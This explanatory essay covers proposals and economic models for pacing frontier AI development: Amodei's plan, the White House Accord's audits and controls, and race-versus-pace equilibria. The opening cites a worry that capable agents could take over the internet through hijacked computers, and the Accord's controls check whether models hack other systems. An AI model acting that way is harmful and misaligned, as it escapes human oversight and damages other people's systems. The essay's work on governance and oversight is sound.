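In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs should slow capability growth now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face breach. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. This was his own judgement, and he cited no measurement for the timeline.

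He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the dangers that researchers needed to study. Today's models do show them, so he believes "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three parts, which he calls embedded evaluators, democratic coordination and global coordination. Embedded evaluators are outsiders with lasting, employee-like access to a lab who check both how it trains its models and the finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.

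| Part of the plan | Who has to act | Progress by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each lab | Anthropic has begun working with them; OpenAI promised in September to adopt them |
| Safety standards and speed limits in democratic countries | Labs and governments | The White House Accord provides for audits and shared standards, but no speed limit |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Governments | The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |

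Sam Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised evaluators at OpenAI. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", though Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

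Musk's version would do much less, because a lab that withholds a model can still use it to build the next one. METR found that this use of models was the main cause of Anthropic's recent speed-up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a certain capability level are *developed*, so delaying a release does not count as pacing.

Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, telling the public that "whoever wins AI wins".

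### What the Accord requires

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The agreement is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems
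- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law as the technology develops.

The Accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. It doesn't create a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so each company can presumably choose its own. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop models, are not signatories.

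Auditors also have a narrow task, which is to assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A lab with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have more access than the Accord requires, and could see problems that a visiting auditor might miss.

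### Since September

In his November follow-up, Amodei reports that Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators. He also welcomes the White House's steps to set up an incident hotline with China and encourage further cooperation. A hotline could stop an accident from becoming a crisis between the two governments, but it doesn't slow either country's labs.

Amodei now wants legislation that requires risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing more generally. He points to California's SB 53 as an existing law on risk assessment. Unlike the Accord, legislation applies even to companies that would rather not take part.

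The lawmakers who led the writing of three state laws on frontier AI safety don't seem to think those laws are enough. In a September statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the labs to work together and wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe caused by the rush to build highly capable AI. Their request suggests that the state laws don't already limit the speed of development.

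### When labs would slow down without a government

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that care only about profit. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability, A, is its total progress so far. Safety research raises a safety threshold at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1.

There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both firms face the same hazard, the chance per year of a disaster that ends their profits for good. A firm's profit is proportional to

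e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's.

Suppose the firms start level, exactly at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β, but they live with the hazard. If both pace, moving at speed g so that they stay at the threshold, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they are safe. When the hazard is a constant, λ, and firms discount future profits at a rate r, each dollar of current yearly profit is worth

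racing together: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

pacing together: 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The hazard must therefore be at least as large as the profit growth the firms give up. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.10, the hazard must be at least 5% a year.

Above this level, pacing together is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone. Racing also remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. With α at 0.25 and β at 0.15, the model has three regions.

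| Yearly hazard above the threshold | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing |
| 5% to 12.5% | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects |
| Above 12.5% | Only pacing |

The following values of a firm's future profits illustrate the middle region, assuming a hazard of 8% and a discount rate of 15%.

| What the firms do | Value, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both pace | 10.0 |
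| Both race | 7.7 |
| This firm paces while its rival races | 3.9 |
| This firm races while its rival paces and never reacts | 18.2 |

Both firms would rather pace together than race together. But if a firm expects its rival to race, slowing down halves the value of its business without reducing the danger, because the rival determines how far capability gets ahead of safety. If it expects its rival to pace, it is tempted to race because that would raise the value of its business to 18.2. It holds back only because the rival would notice and start racing too, which would lower that value towards 7.7. Labs can therefore slow down without a government, provided that each expects the others to slow down and can see whether they do.

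The 5% depends on made-up growth rates. If full speed made both firms' profits grow 40% a year instead of 10%, the hazard would have to reach 20% before pacing could last. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, so competing labs may keep racing at a level of danger that most people would find appalling. But the firms in the model ignore all harm to anyone else, and executives who care about that harm would slow down sooner. Better safety research also helps. If it raises g to 0.8, the two boundaries in the example drop from 5% and 12.5% to 2% and 5%.

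The decision to pause also depends on how far capability is already ahead of safety. With the same numbers as before, two level firms would stop and wait for safety to catch up only if this took less than about two years and three months. During a longer pause, they would lose too much growth and bear too much risk for it to be worthwhile. Pacing also requires a firm with a lead to let its rival draw level, a further sacrifice that would be hard to explain to new shareholders.

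### Hidden progress and mistrust

Labs often use a model internally for some time before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a rival can see a firm's progress, during which the firm can race unnoticed and build a lead. In the example, pacing can last with a delay of up to about eight months if the hazard is 5.5% a year, 16 months if it is 6%, and four and a half years if it is 8%. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Above the 12.5% boundary, pacing can last however long the delay is.

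Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay, but only if competitors find out what the evaluators see. METR's redacted October assessment was a partial example, since Anthropic's rivals learned from it roughly how much the company had sped up. The Accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits, so an auditor could see a lab speed up without other labs finding out.

Fudenberg and Koh's July paper models trust between firms that can't restart once they stop, where each thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, both firms keep going until disaster strikes, while if it is high, two sensible firms almost certainly stop in time. At levels in between, either outcome is possible. Musk's remark that research is unlikely to slow would make a rival less trusting.

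More openness can make an early stop harder to achieve. A firm that can quickly find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for proof before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Somewhat faster detection can have this effect when trust is moderate, until detection becomes fast enough to make stopping worthwhile again.

### A common rule in Gan's model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference a binding rule could make. Its model covers the period from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI, milestones that the AI Futures Project uses. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, and a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

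| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% | 35% at the other two | About 20 months for the other two | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A month's delay lowers the value a racing lab expects by 2.75%: 0.25 points from waiting longer for the payoff and 2.5 points from a worse chance of winning. Slowing down alone also reduces only the third of the hazard that comes from that lab. The lab will therefore accept another month only if a month's delay by all three labs would lower the total hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, no lab falls behind and the hazard from all three falls at once, so a 0.25% reduction is enough.

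That is why one careful lab reduces the risk so little. Its rivals slow down from 50% to 35%, but they still reach the end of the period only about two months late. The risk falls by 18 percentage points, roughly a quarter of the reduction if the same limit applied to all three labs.

Audits alone would not slow the labs in this model, because reaching AGI a month earlier would be worth as much as before. They could still reduce the risk by making labs work more on safety. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its compute, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. But the labs respond to the lower risk by raising their research share from 50% to 75%.

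Real audits might slow development more than Gan's model suggests, because the model leaves out delays from fixing the problems auditors find. The Accord asks board committees to make sure that companies fix these problems, and OpenAI's pauses showed that this can take time. Even so, a lab could limit the delays by choosing a lenient auditor or a quick fix.

None of these numbers is a measurement. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on research, then adjusted the strength of competition until the model produced that share. The 69 months come from a calculation that uses the 18 months as an input. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, a common rule would reduce it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain.

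The benefit of delay also depends on how quickly researchers are assumed to learn about safety. If they learned nothing useful in the extra time, slowing down would increase the risk in this model, because the world would spend longer with dangerous systems.

Gan finds that labs would all choose the slow pace without a rule if every lab published its capability research at once, because none could get ahead. Real labs are unlikely to meet this ideal, since they would have to give up every trade secret. Foreign competitors could also read what they published.

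### Objections to slowing down together

Many American policymakers fear that a slowdown would let China take the lead. Amodei shares this concern, and wants to keep advanced chips from China and stop its labs from copying American models without permission, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If these measures worked, American labs could slow down for roughly as long as their lead lasts. Chinese labs might also slow somewhat, because they would have fewer new methods to copy. But the same measures make a joint agreement harder, because the Chinese government has little reason to slow down if it believes they are meant to hold China back. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to do that and preserve an American monopoly.

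Other critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. An agreement between competitors to develop more slowly looks a lot like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, and Gan notes that even the Accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. A rule that applied only above a high capability level would leave smaller companies free to catch up but would still protect the leaders from being overtaken, so it matters a great deal who sets the level.

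Delay would also hurt everyone who would benefit from AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years, a year's delay would lose 2% of them, while a catastrophe could lose them all. By this rough comparison, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. Patients who would die during that year could reasonably object to this calculation. Investors would also lose money, because about a third of American wealth is in shares tied to AI, according to Axios.

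Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei has to assume that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. If the best current safety practices are far from good enough, encouraging other labs to match them does too little good to justify everyone racing towards superintelligence.

The most practical difficulty is checking that everyone complies. Satellite images can show how large a data centre is, but not whether its chips are serving customers or doing research. The stricter the rule, the more time a lab can gain from a small deception. By Gan's formula, a lab that secretly used 1% of its compute for capability research, when the rule allowed 0.06%, would finish in about 46 months instead of 69. To catch it, inspectors would have to notice that less than 1% of its compute had been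 diverted. Under the milder rule, which allows 7.7%, a lab would have to double its research share to gain about five months, which would be much harder to hide.
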